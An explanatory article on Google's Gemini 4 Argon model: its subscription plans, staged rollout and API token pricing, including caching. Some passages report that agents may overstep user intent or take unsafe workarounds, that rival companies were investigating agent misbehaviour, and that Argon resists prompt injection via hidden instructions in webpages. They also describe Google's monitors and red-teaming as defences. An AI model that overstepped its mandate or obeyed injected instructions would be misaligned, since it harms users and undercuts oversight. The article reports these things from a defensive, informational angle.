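# Gemini 4 Argon: Price, Paid Access and Rollout

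## What is Gemini 4 Argon, and how is access to such a model sold?

Gemini 4 Argon is a large language model from Google that takes in text, images, audio or video and generates text in reply. Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of models and the chatbot that runs on them, and Argon was the family's first fourth-generation model released to the public. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and opened it to paying customers on 13 October. The announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described it as a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defence.

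By October Google was also recommending Argon for finance, law and science. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a news summary of the company's second announcement, gives an example of the kind of work Google has in mind. The Chrome browser team used Argon to separate the core code for handling webpages from an old folder of roughly 6 million lines, inside a codebase of 40 million, and finished months of restructuring in weeks. Google also reported that its engineers submitted over 35% more code from AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and run software as they go. It said rollbacks, where engineers withdraw a change that has gone wrong, fell by nearly a third. These are a vendor's figures about its own staff, and they are hard to interpret without knowing which tools the engineers had before.

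Google also pitched Argon to people who never write code. It promised clearer prose, with less hedging and fewer clichés, and a model that keeps to a requested style over a long conversation. Google said that Argon requests human approval when it hits an obstacle, whereas a less careful model might use an unsafe workaround. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, pointed out that the safety results come from Google's own testing and that real use had yet to confirm them.

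### A late flagship

Google needed a top-end model by the autumn of 2026. It had been releasing its smaller, cheaper Flash models at a record pace, with four in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). But it repeatedly delayed its intended flagship, the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, and then dropped it in September. *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* (The News International, 2026) described Argon's release as an attempt to recover ground lost to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, after months of leadership upheaval at Google's DeepMind laboratory. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had come out only days before Google unveiled Argon (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*).

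In July, Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported that competition had shifted from test scores towards offering the best model at the lowest price, amid a surge in the use of open models, which anyone can download and which can cost less to run. Google was competing on price with its Flash models, but it had no flagship to price until Argon.

### By the month or by the token

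Google sells access to its models in two main ways. Individuals can subscribe monthly to use the models in Google's own products. Developers and businesses can pay per use through the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model and receive answers.

A plan has a fixed price and a limit on use. Until May 2026, Google set that limit as a number of prompts per day. It then began basing limits on computing effort because, Google (2026) explained, a short text question takes far less computing than a video or a difficult coding job. Each request now uses up part of an allowance, depending on how complex the prompt is, which features it uses and how long the chat is. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit. Google switches subscribers who use up their allowance for the largest models to a smaller one.

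Google charges for API use at a rate per million tokens, with no monthly fee of this kind. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide for developers, puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word.

Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including the question, the instructions and any accompanying documents. Output tokens are everything the model generates, including its reasoning. Before it answers, a model such as Argon usually works through the problem in text, trying steps and checking them. Customers pay for these reasoning tokens (Google also calls them thinking tokens), even though they may see only a summary of them or nothing at all. Google Cloud, the company's cloud-computing arm, labels the output charge "response and reasoning" on its price list for Argon.

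With both rates quoted per million tokens, the bill for one request is:

(input tokens × input rate + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose a law firm's software sends Argon 75,000 words of contracts, or about 100,000 input tokens, and asks for a list of risky clauses. The model generates 18,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 2,000-token answer of about 1,500 words. At Argon's introductory rates of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input and output cost 20 cents each, so the firm pays 40 cents. The reasoning accounts for 18 of those cents. Ten thousand such requests would cost $4,000.

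The output rate in this example is five times the input rate. Generating output ties up expensive hardware for longer than processing input, which gives providers a reason to charge more for it. A model can process a long input largely in parallel, but it has to generate output one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

### Why repeated input can cost less

Software that calls a model tends to send the same text repeatedly. The model retains nothing between requests, so the software has to resend the whole conversation with each new message. Coding agents are an extreme case. An agent that sends the same 100,000 tokens of code at each of 50 steps uses five million input tokens, and all but the first 100,000 are repeats.

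A provider can avoid most of the work on those repeats. When a model processes an input, it calculates a long list of numbers to represent each token, and it uses these numbers whenever it generates new text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. So if two requests open with the same 100,000 tokens, the numbers for those tokens are the same both times. The provider can store them from the first request, load them for the second, and calculate only what comes after. This is called caching, and the text whose numbers are reused is called cached input.

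The match has to start at the beginning of the prompt. If a developer changes one word on the first page, the stored results are useless from that word on. Developers therefore put fixed material such as instructions, contracts and code first, and the new question last. Caching doesn't help with output, which the model generates afresh each time. The provider also still has some costs for cached input, because the stored numbers take up memory and the model has to read them as it writes. Google therefore charges for cached input, but at a lower rate than for new input.

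### Google's products and plans

Customers can use Argon in several Google products:

- The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, which runs on phones and in a web browser.
- AI Mode is a part of Google Search that answers a query with text from a model and takes follow-up questions.
- Antigravity is Google's coding tool, in which AI agents write, test and deploy software.
- AI Studio is a website where developers try out Google's models and start building with the API.

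Google sells consumer access through three monthly plans, AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. AI Ultra comes in two sizes.

| Plan | US price per month | Gemini app limit, against a free account | Price per multiple of the free limit | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free app account | $0 | 1× | – | 15 GB |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | 2× | $2.50 | 400 GB |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 4× | $5.00 | 5 TB |
| AI Ultra, smaller | $99.99 | 20× | $5.00 | from 20 TB |
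| AI Ultra, larger | $199.99 | 80× | $2.50 | from 20 TB |

These prices come from Google's US plan page, *Get more out of Gemini*, as of mid-November 2026. Google's earlier announcements suggest that they also applied in October. In May, Google introduced the $100 version of AI Ultra, cut the larger version from $250 to $200, and left the price of AI Pro unchanged. On 8 June, it lowered the price of AI Plus from $7.99 to $4.99 and doubled the plan's storage, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Plus gets price drop to $4.99 and storage bump* (2026).

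AI Plus is for people who want somewhat more of the everyday chatbot and extras such as video generation. AI Pro was the cheapest plan with Argon at the October launch, and it includes entry-level limits in Antigravity. AI Ultra is for heavy users. Google designed the $100 version for developers, technical leads and others who would reach AI Pro's limits in a working day.

The fourth column of the table is calculated from Google's figures. Moving from AI Pro to the smaller AI Ultra plan multiplies both the price and the allowance by five, so there is no volume discount. Only the $200 plan lowers the unit price, to the same level as AI Plus. The measure is crude because the plans are bundles. AI Pro includes a reduced version of YouTube Premium that Google values at $8.99 a month, and AI Ultra includes the full version, so part of each fee pays for something other than Gemini.

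Google states these limits only as multiples of the free allowance and gives no figure for the allowance itself. This is the larger difficulty for a buyer, who cannot tell from the plan page how many questions to Argon a month's fee will cover, or compare that fee with the API's price per token. Plan and API pricing are linked in Antigravity, where a Pro or Ultra subscriber who runs out of allowance can buy AI credits to continue. Google deducts those credits according to the API price of the model in use.

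### Two meanings of "free"

Google gives away two different things, and people call both of them free access to Gemini.

A free app account lets a person use the chatbot and requires only a Google Account. In mid-November it included Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightest models, as well as image generation and Deep Research, a tool that searches many sources and writes up the results. Its usage limits are the lowest that Google sets.

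The free API tier is for developers whose software calls a model. Google charges nothing for input or output tokens on this tier, but it offers only certain models and limits how fast developers can send requests. It also uses their content to improve its products, which would rule out the free tier for some companies. Puter notes that Google does not use content this way on the paid tier.

Google decides separately whether to include a model in the free app and in the free API tier, and Argon came with neither. Google had also limited Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an earlier high-end model, to paying API customers. As a result, curious users can't try Argon in a chat window for free, and students and small start-ups have to pay before they can build a prototype on it.

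Google advertises both AI Studio and Antigravity as free to start, but that offer covers only the tools and a limited choice of models. In October, a developer could use AI Studio and run some of Google's other models without paying, but Oberoi reported that using Argon required the paid API tier.

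## Who could use Argon, and from when?

Google released Argon in stages, first to its own employees, then to vetted cybersecurity teams on 30 September 2026 and to paying customers on 13 October. It left out free app accounts and AI Plus, its cheapest paid plan, and gave no date for adding either. Google then added newer Gemini 4 models so quickly that Argon's place in the range was uncertain by December.

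| Date in 2026 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Opened the Fairwind Program for cybersecurity defenders, with a smaller model |
| 30 September | Unveiled Argon and began giving it to Fairwind members |
| 13 October | Opened Argon to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, paying developers and businesses |
| 15 October | Began adding Argon to Antigravity for AI Pro subscribers |
| 28 October | Announced Gemini 4 Carbon |
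| 10 November | Opened Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers and paying developers |
| 18 November | Introduced Gemini 4 Neon |
| 2 December | Introduced two voice models, Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate |
| By early December | Had also added Gemini 4 Hydrogen |

### Google's own staff

Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it, according to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026). Some had agents translating old C and C++ code into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The largest project was the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, at more than 800,000 lines. Agents also rewrote 32,000 lines of a video decoder that engineers had already moved to Rust, and it now runs 2.7 times faster than the engineers' version. Other agents searched Google's data centres for wasted memory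 and freed more than 300 tebibytes, roughly the memory of 20,000 ordinary laptops.

Employees may have disagreed about how good the model was. Tulsee Doshi, head of Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Axios that many of them relied on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems. But *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) also cited a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that some employees had found its performance lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate. Both accounts could be true of a group of thousands. Google also chose which projects to publicise.

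### The Fairwind stage

Outside Google, only members of the Fairwind Program could use Argon at first. Google had launched the programme on 3 September with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a smaller model for security work. By the end of the month, more than 650 organisations had joined, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

In its launch post, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google said defenders faced a choice between huge frontier models, which might be expensive and hard to control across a company's code, and smaller open models, which might struggle with complicated repairs. Google offered Fairwind to a chosen group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners to address this problem.

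Defenders get Argon first because a model that can find a flaw in hospital software can help the supplier repair it or help a criminal break in. If defenders get the model a few weeks early, they can find and repair some flaws before attackers have the same tool. Kanchwala reports in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that the security firm Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw that exposed personal data in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Google said that earlier frontier models had missed it.

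Google also gave Fairwind members a version of the model without cyber guardrails, the restrictions that make the ordinary version refuse certain security tasks. Defenders often need to do what attackers do, such as writing code that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is real, and the ordinary version may refuse to help.

Google therefore set conditions on the organisations. According to Google DeepMind's web page *Fairwind Program*, the company gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services, and checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Members may use the models only for cyber defence or academic research, which can include simulating authorised attacks, reverse-engineering software and analysing malware. They may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident-response and penetration-testing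 teams, must track which employees use it, and may not share or resell it. Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, so an independent researcher without a Cloud account would have to open one before applying.

### Why paying customers waited two weeks

On 30 September, Google gave no date for a wider release. Kanchwala reported that Google promised access "as soon as possible", starting with paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers.

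Google explained the delay as a matter of safety. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief AI architect, wrote that releasing a model this capable "requires a phased approach", and the company said it was still strengthening safeguards against people who might use Argon for cyberattacks or to develop weapons. It described several kinds of protection:

- **Misuse.** Google monitors activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it works, for signs of dangerous use. Teams inside and outside the company attack the safeguards to find weaknesses.
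- **Prompt injection.** An attacker can hide instructions in a webpage or document, hoping that an agent will read them and obey. Google called Argon its most resistant model yet to this kind of attack.
- **Agents that overstep.** Separate monitors follow Argon's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended.

Google was collecting early testers' feedback to improve the guardrails before it gave access to developers, businesses and consumers, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs* (2026), a summary of Google's monthly news post.

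It's unclear how much Fairwind members could contribute to that, since their version had no cyber guardrails. They couldn't report that a guardrail had wrongly blocked them or failed to stop an attack. They could show Google what the unrestricted model was capable of and what legitimate security work looks like, which would help it decide what the public version should refuse. Google would still have to test the finished guardrails some other way, presumably with its teams of mock attackers.

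The US government also had a role, though probably a smaller one in the two-week gap. Google said on 30 September that it was taking part in the government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Government evaluators had carried out more than 40 evaluations since 2024, but only under agreements with two companies. The Next Web reported that new agreements extended the arrangement to Google, Microsoft and xAI. A company that found dangerous capabilities in its own model could still legally decline to submit it.

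The timing suggests that this process is unlikely to explain the whole delay. R&D World reported that a June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". Fairwind members appear to be such partners. If Google followed that timetable, the government's early access began before 30 September and had ended by the time the first defenders got the model.

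Google said it waited because its own safeguards needed more work. It didn't attribute the wait to the government or link 13 October to the end of an official test. The government may still have been testing during the first half of October, and its findings may have affected the safeguards. Google mentioned the government's process alongside its gradual release, which suggests that the two overlapped.

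Google had looked slow over the summer, but Mills suggested that the extra time for a cautious release might count against it less given its rivals' recent problems. Mills noted that OpenAI had recently scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security issues, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

### What opened on 13 October

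Almost everyone had to pay to use Argon, although Google titled the web page of its October announcement "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone".

| Product | Who could use Argon on 13 October | Who could not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers | AI Plus subscribers and free app accounts |
| AI Mode in Google Search | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers | AI Plus subscribers and free app accounts |
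| Antigravity | AI Ultra subscribers | AI Pro subscribers (until 15 October), AI Plus subscribers and free users |
| AI Studio and Android Studio | Developers on the paid API tier | Developers on the free API tier |
| Gemini API | Developers on the paid API tier | Developers on the free API tier |
| Gemini for business | Business customers | People without a business subscription |

Android Studio is Google's program for writing Android apps.

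Google opened Argon to more subscribers than it had planned two weeks before. In September it had planned to start with AI Ultra subscribers, who pay $99.99 a month or more, but in October it included AI Pro, at $19.99 a month, from the first day. However, Google stated on its plans page that Argon was still rolling out to Pro subscribers, according to Riley (2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers*. Companies often release new features to one batch of accounts at a time, so some Pro subscribers may not have found Argon in their app that day.

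Antigravity, Google's coding tool, was the only product in which Google initially withheld Argon from AI Pro subscribers. On 14 October, *Google ouvre Gemini 4 Argon à ses abonnés AI Pro* (Guyot, 2026) described Argon in Antigravity as still reserved for Ultra. The restriction lasted about two days. On the evening of 15 October, California time, *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity* (Schoon, 2026) reported that Google was extending access to AI Pro.

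The change mattered because, without Antigravity, Google's main coding tool, Pro subscribers could ask Argon about code in the chatbot but couldn't give it a whole project. By late October, the offer also covered some business users. *Gemini 4 Argon chega ao Pro e Ultra no app* (Batista, 2026) listed eligible subscriptions to Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for companies, among those that included Argon in Antigravity.

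Google waived payment for some scientists. Up to 10,000 could apply for six months of free access to the highest usage tier in Antigravity. If that tier matches the larger AI Ultra plan, each place would be worth about $1,200 at the US subscription price.

After the public release, paying customers got Argon with its cyber guardrails in place. Security teams that wanted the unrestricted version still had to apply to the Fairwind Program and pass Google's checks, whatever plan they paid for.

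Access to Argon did not guarantee access to all the app features Google launched alongside it. Pro and Ultra subscribers got a tasks mode, in which Gemini continues a job after the user has left the computer. It can use more than 40 connected apps, for example to order groceries or book a restaurant table, but Google offered it only in certain countries at first. Antigravity's coding agents also became available in the Gemini app for Mac, though Batista noted that this feature was only in English and required a compatible Mac.

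### The plans Google left out

AI Plus subscribers paid Google every month but had the same access to Argon as people who paid nothing. Mills had reported in September that paying subscribers would get Argon first, which could have given them reason to expect priority.

Free users and AI Plus subscribers had no access to Argon, although they had limited access to Gemini 3.1 Pro when it was the most capable model in the app's main menu in April 2026. Google gave free accounts "basic access" to that model, without promising a number of prompts. AI Plus subscribers could send it up to 30 prompts a day, AI Pro subscribers 100 and AI Ultra subscribers 500.

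Google had also restricted Gemini 3.8 Flash to AI Pro and AI Ultra when it reached the app, according to an earlier report in *BIT magazine*, which published Batista's article. Flash was a smaller model that Google had promoted for its low cost, so the expense of running a flagship can't fully explain the restriction on Argon.

### Limits on use, age and country

Subscribers with access to Argon still had usage limits. Google warned that premium models use up the app's allowance faster, so subscribers would reach their limit sooner with Argon than with a Flash model. AI Ultra had higher Argon limits than AI Pro.

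On its April help page, Google also reserved the right to change the limits without notice, including when heavy demand strained its computers. It said any cuts would affect users without a Pro or Ultra plan first, so Argon's subscribers had some protection in busy periods but no guaranteed minimum.

In a single request, Argon can take in up to 1 million tokens, which Google equates to about 1,500 pages of text or 30,000 lines of code. It can also generate up to 1 million tokens, compared with 64,000 for earlier Gemini models, so an agent can work for much longer before it has to stop. These limits are separate from a monthly plan's allowance, which may run out well before a subscriber reaches the output limit.

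To use the Gemini app with a paid AI plan, a person in most countries must be at least 13, or older where local rules require it. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the minimum age is 18, according to Google. Google may withhold some features from teenagers who can subscribe. When it introduced computing-based limits in May, it applied them only to adults and left the limits for younger users unchanged.

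These rules cover personal Google accounts. Work and school accounts have separate terms, so an employee's access depends on what the employer has bought.

Google called the launch global, but it could reach only countries where Google sells the plans. The company's April list for AI Pro and AI Ultra covered more than 150 countries and territories, including the United States, India, Brazil, Nigeria and nearly all of Europe. Mainland China, Hong Kong and Russia were not on it. AI Ultra subscribers who travel to a country without the plan lose access until they return to a supported country.

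### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

For four weeks, Argon was the only general-purpose Gemini 4 model Google sold to the public. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and opened it to customers on 10 November, a wait of 13 days, the same as Argon's. Two cases can't establish a routine, but the match is a reason to be careful with the safety explanation for Argon's wait. A fixed testing period or a planned publicity schedule would explain equal gaps more naturally than safeguards that happened to take the same time twice.

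Carbon's terms were stricter than Argon's. According to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's product notices, consumers needed AI Ultra to use Carbon in the Gemini app, AI Mode, Antigravity or AI Studio. Developers could use it through the paid API tier in AI Studio and Android Studio, and business teams through Gemini for Business. The main difference was that Google did not include AI Pro subscribers in Carbon's release, although they had received Argon in the app on its first public day.

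When Google opened access to Carbon on 10 November, it still recommended Argon for most software and knowledge work. That advice made particular sense for AI Pro subscribers, who could use Argon but not Carbon.

Neon followed on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. Google had also marketed Argon for coding and office work, so Neon overlapped with it more directly than an expensive model for AI Ultra subscribers would. Google had also added Gemini 4 Hydrogen to the family by early December.

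On 2 December Google introduced Gemini 4 Live, for spoken conversation, and Gemini 4 Live Translate, for translation in more than 70 languages. Google was rolling them out across the Gemini app, Search, its translation and video-call services, and developer tools. Both models have a different purpose from Argon, so a programmer or lawyer had little reason to switch to them.

### Argon's status in December

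In early December, Google published a guide to trying Gemini 4 that covered Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon but not Argon. Google may have withdrawn Argon or been preparing to, or it may have still been selling Argon and left it out to promote newer models.

The better evidence suggests that Argon stayed on sale through the API. In October, Google announced that Argon's introductory rate would end on 30 November and that a higher rate would apply from 1 December. It would have had little reason to set a December price for a model it meant to withdraw in November. Providers also usually give notice before withdrawing a model, because developers write its name into their software and a sudden withdrawal would break their products. Still, the October announcement shows only what Google intended at the time, and its plans could have changed over the following seven weeks.

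It is unclear whether subscribers could still select Argon in the app in December. Google can remove a model from the app's menu without breaking anyone's software, and a monthly subscription has no separate price for Argon that would reveal the company's plans. Removal would affect AI Pro subscribers most, because they could switch to Carbon only by moving to a plan that costs five times as much.

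## What does Argon cost through the API?

Since 1 December 2026, Google has charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Argon on its standard tier. From the public launch on 13 October until 30 November, it charged half as much. Developers can pay less if they accept slower replies or resend text that Google has recently processed. They pay more for faster service or to choose where Google processes their requests.

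Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the rates below for companies that use Argon through Google's cloud business. Each cell gives the introductory rate, then the full rate, in US dollars per million tokens.

| Service | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $2.00 → $4.00 | $0.10 → $0.20 | $10.00 → $20.00 |
| Batch or flex | $1.00 → $2.00 | $0.05 → $0.10 | $5.00 → $10.00 |
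| Priority | $3.60 → $7.20 | $0.18 → $0.36 | $18.00 → $36.00 |
| Standard, non-global | $2.20 → $4.40 | $0.11 → $0.22 | $11.00 → $22.00 |

The table corrects Google's price for non-global output from December to $22. Google's list repeats the global price of $20, apparently by mistake. The corrected price fits the 10% surcharge on all the other Argon rates and matches the figure in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026).

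Developers who buy directly from Google through AI Studio pay the same rates for standard, batch, flex and priority processing. The input rate is also the same for text, images, video and audio, whereas Google charges extra for audio on some older models.

In every row, cached input costs a twentieth as much as new input. One output token costs the same as five new input tokens or 100 cached ones.

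### What each processing tier buys

All the tiers run the same model, so paying more makes replies faster but not better. Standard is the default and suits software whose users are waiting for an answer. Batch lets a developer submit many requests together and collect the results later. Flex costs the same as batch, but the developer sends requests one at a time and accepts that replies may be slow. Priority is for software that must respond without delay, such as a tool that helps support staff during a live call.

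Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for choosing between models, recommends batch for test runs and backlogs, and flex for live services that can tolerate a wait. Google has a reason to discount both, since it can run work that isn't urgent when its hardware would otherwise be idle.

Morph gives the example of a job with 3 million input tokens and 900,000 output tokens a day. On the standard tier, without caching, it cost $15 a day at the introductory rate and costs $30 at the full rate. At the full rate, it costs $15 on batch or flex and $54 on priority. A developer who moved such a job from standard to batch or flex on 1 December therefore avoided the whole price rise.

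A coding agent needs each reply before it can send its next request, so it can't submit all its steps as one batch. Flex could work for an agent that runs overnight, but a programmer watching the screen may find it too slow.

Companies on Google Cloud choose an endpoint, the address to which their software sends requests, and pay a surcharge on top of the tier price if it is non-global. Google can process requests to the global endpoint wherever it has room, while a non-global endpoint limits processing to a particular part of the world. Some companies need that limit because of laws or contracts about where their data may go. At the full rate, Priority processing through a non-global endpoint costs $7.92 for input and $39.60 for output, almost double the standard global price.

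Large customers may pay less than these list prices. Google Cloud's savings plans discount eligible products for companies that commit to spending a certain amount. Google also advertises volume discounts for enterprise customers, along with provisioned throughput, which is computing capacity reserved for one customer.

### The discount for cached input

Google takes 95% off the input rate for the part of a prompt that matches earlier text when it can reuse its work on that text. Google Cloud calls this implicit caching, turns it on by default for every customer, and charges nothing for storage.

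The same caching guide gives the discount as 90%, which would have made Argon's cached input $0.20 at the introductory rate instead of $0.10. The 95% figure is more reliable for Argon because the price list has a separate cached rate for each model, while the guide covers many models at once. Google also advertised 95% when it opened Argon to the public.

Argon supports only implicit caching, according to Morph. Some other Google models also offer explicit caching, where a developer chooses what to store and for how long, and pays a storage fee. The discount is then guaranteed whenever a request uses that material. Argon users avoid the fee, but they can't pay to keep a large manual or codebase in the cache for weeks.

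They also can't be sure of a discount on any given request. Google first keeps Argon's stored results in fast memory, then moves them to slower, durable storage when it needs the space. Later requests can still use them there. Everything expires within 24 hours, and Google removes most entries sooner. If a law firm asks Argon about a 500,000-token file every Monday, it pays the full $2 for that input each week. If it asked a second question a few minutes later, the same file would probably cost about 10 cents.

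Several other things can prevent a discount:

- The prompt may be too short. In September, before Argon's release, Google required at least 4,096 input tokens for caching on its recent models. If Argon has the same minimum, a prompt of less than about 3,000 words gets no discount.
- The opening may change. A developer who puts the current time at the top of every prompt gets no discount.
- The request may come from a different project. Google Cloud customers divide their work into projects, and Google never shares cached text between them. Two teams that send the same code from separate projects each pay the full rate for it once.
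- The company may have turned caching off. Google lets customers do this if they don't want it to retain their data, even for a day.

Google Cloud advises developers to send similar requests close together. It also warns developers with many users to keep each user's cached data separate, so that an agent can't reuse one person's private information for another. Separating the data may reduce the savings.

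Google doesn't currently charge extra to store text. It will start doing so for Neon and Hydrogen on 12 January 2027, but it lists no such charge for Argon.

The average price of input depends on how much of it Google reads from the cache. Let *p* be the price of new input and *h* the share of input tokens that come from the cache. The rest of the input, 1 − *h*, costs *p*, and the cached share costs 0.05*p*. The average is therefore:

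*p* × (1 − *h*) + 0.05*p* × *h* = *p* × (1 − 0.95*h*)

| Share of input read from cache | Average price per million, introductory | Average price per million, full |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 50% | $1.05 | $2.10 |
| 80% | $0.48 | $0.96 |
| 90% | $0.29 | $0.58 |
| 95% | $0.195 | $0.39 |

A small increase in caching lowers the average price by a larger percentage for a developer who already uses the cache heavily. Going from no caching to 10% lowers the average price by 9.5%, while going from 80% to 90% lowers it by about 40%, because it halves the input billed at the full price.

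Better caching could also offset December's price rise for some developers. A developer who cached nothing in November could keep the same average input price by getting about 53% of input from the cache. One who was already at 90% would need to reach almost 98%, which may be impossible if each request contains new material.

### One agent's bill

Suppose a coding agent sends 16 requests. The first contains 50,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each later request repeats everything sent so far and adds 10,000 new tokens, such as the agent's last answer and test results. The final request is 200,000 tokens long.

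The 16 requests contain 2 million input tokens in total, of which only 200,000 are new. The other 1.8 million are repeats, and in this example Google reads all of them from the cache. The agent receives 60,000 output tokens, including reasoning tokens.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Introductory rate | Full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $0.18 | $0.36 |
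| Output | 60,000 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Total | 2,060,000 | $1.18 | $2.36 |
| Total without caching | 2,060,000 | $4.60 | $9.20 |

Caching cuts this bill by 74%. A company that turned it off to avoid storing data with Google would pay nearly four times as much for the same work.

Caching also raises output's share of the cost from 13% to half, even though output makes up only 3% of the tokens. A developer whose repeated input is already cached may therefore save more by getting the model to reason less than by shortening the prompt.

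The total scales with the tier and endpoint rates. At the full rate, this job would cost $1.18 on flex, $4.25 on priority and $2.60 on the standard tier through a non-global endpoint.

The $2.36 total optimistically assumes that Google finds every repeated token in the cache. If it found none for the last request, it would bill 190,000 repeated tokens at $4 per million instead of 20 cents, adding 72 cents, or almost a third, to the total. This could happen if, before that request, the programmer stopped for the weekend or edited the opening instructions.

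With each reply, Google reports how many input tokens came from the cache and how many tokens the model used for reasoning, so developers can check what they paid for. Reasoning use is harder to control because some problems may need far more of it than others. Faisal estimated that a team making 10,000 calls a month with a large cached prompt would pay about $2,280 at the full rate. If reasoning doubled the output, the same prompts would cost about $3,880.

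### The end of the introductory rate

Argon's API prices doubled on 1 December, as Google had planned, after a seven-week introductory period. Faisal reported that day that the higher rates applied on every tier and to cached input.

The exact time of the change is less clear. Google applied the same rates and end date to Gemini 4 Carbon, and EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) noted in November that the company hadn't given an hour or a time zone. That would matter only to someone with a lot of work running around midnight, since a batch submitted on 30 November and finished on 1 December might have been charged at either rate.

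Google doubled every token rate, so the same work with the same number of tokens costs exactly twice as much. Faisal argues that the increase is harsher than it looks because Google bills reasoning at the output rate. But Google billed reasoning that way in November too, so it adds to both the old and new bills without making the increase steeper.

Google quoted discounted rates to developers who bought directly, but gave Google Cloud customers 50% of their "net spend" on the model back as credits. A Google Cloud customer that used $1,000 of Argon at the full rate would receive $500 in credits, which brought its cost down to the introductory rate.

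"Net" normally means after other discounts. If Google used the word that way, a company with its own 10% discount would have owed $900 for the same usage and received $450 back. The final cost is the same whichever discount comes first, but the credit would be less than half the list price.

The arrangement could also have confused anyone who tracked spending before credits were applied. Their reports would have shown Argon at $4 and $20 throughout, and the only visible change in December would have been the end of the credits. A team that had budgeted from the amounts after credits had to double its budget.

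Google excluded Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive from the introductory rate. This version appears to be the one Google offers Fairwind members without cyber guardrails. Security teams that paid for it were already paying $4 and $20, so their price didn't change in December.

### Failed requests

Google normally charges only for requests that succeed. If its servers return an error, the customer pays for neither the input nor the output.

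Since 13 November, Google has made an exception for very long outputs. If a request times out after Argon has generated more than 32,000 tokens, Google can charge for "retrievable token usage". A timeout happens when the customer's software stops waiting for a reply or Google's server runs out of time. The price list doesn't define "retrievable", but the word suggests that customers pay only for output they can still collect.

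The rule makes sense for a model that can write up to a million tokens at once, because Google could otherwise spend a long time generating text that nobody pays for. But customers now risk paying for unfinished replies. At the full rate, 32,000 output tokens cost 64 cents, and a reply that reached 200,000 tokens before it failed could cost $4. Many programs automatically retry after a timeout. If the second attempt also ran too long, the customer could pay another $4 and still have no finished answer.

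Developers can reduce this risk by allowing more time for long replies or by splitting the work into smaller requests. Google charges for the input to each request, but it can usually read most of the repeated input from the cache.

### Search fees

Google charges separately for grounding, the feature that lets Argon search Google before it answers. Customers get 5,000 free search queries a month and then pay $14 per 1,000. All of a customer's Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models share the free allowance, so another model's searches can use it up before Argon makes any.

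Google charges by the search query, and Argon may run several queries to answer one question. Morph gives the example of an agent that handles 20,000 requests a month and runs two queries for each. After the 5,000 free queries, the remaining 35,000 cost $490.

For short answers, searches can cost more than tokens. At the full rate, a question that uses 2,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and three searches costs 2.8 cents for the tokens and 4.2 cents for the searches. Google doesn't charge for the input tokens that Search supplies, so longer search results don't add to the input cost.

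Google charges the same $14 per 1,000 Google Maps lookups, with 5,000 free each month. It charges $2.50 per 1,000 prompts to ground answers in a company's own data. The search fee did not change on 1 December, so the total bill for a customer who made many searches less than doubled.

### The million-token limit

Argon's input and output share one limit of 1,048,576 tokens per request, called the context window. A developer who sends 900,000 tokens of code leaves about 148,000 for the reasoning and the answer.

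The default output limit is much lower, though developers can change it. AI Toolbox (2026), a guide from a company that makes browser extensions for chatbots, puts the default at 65,536 tokens per reply. A reply of that length costs $1.31 at the full rate. The default therefore prevents some unexpectedly high charges, but developers who want a very long document in a single reply have to raise it.

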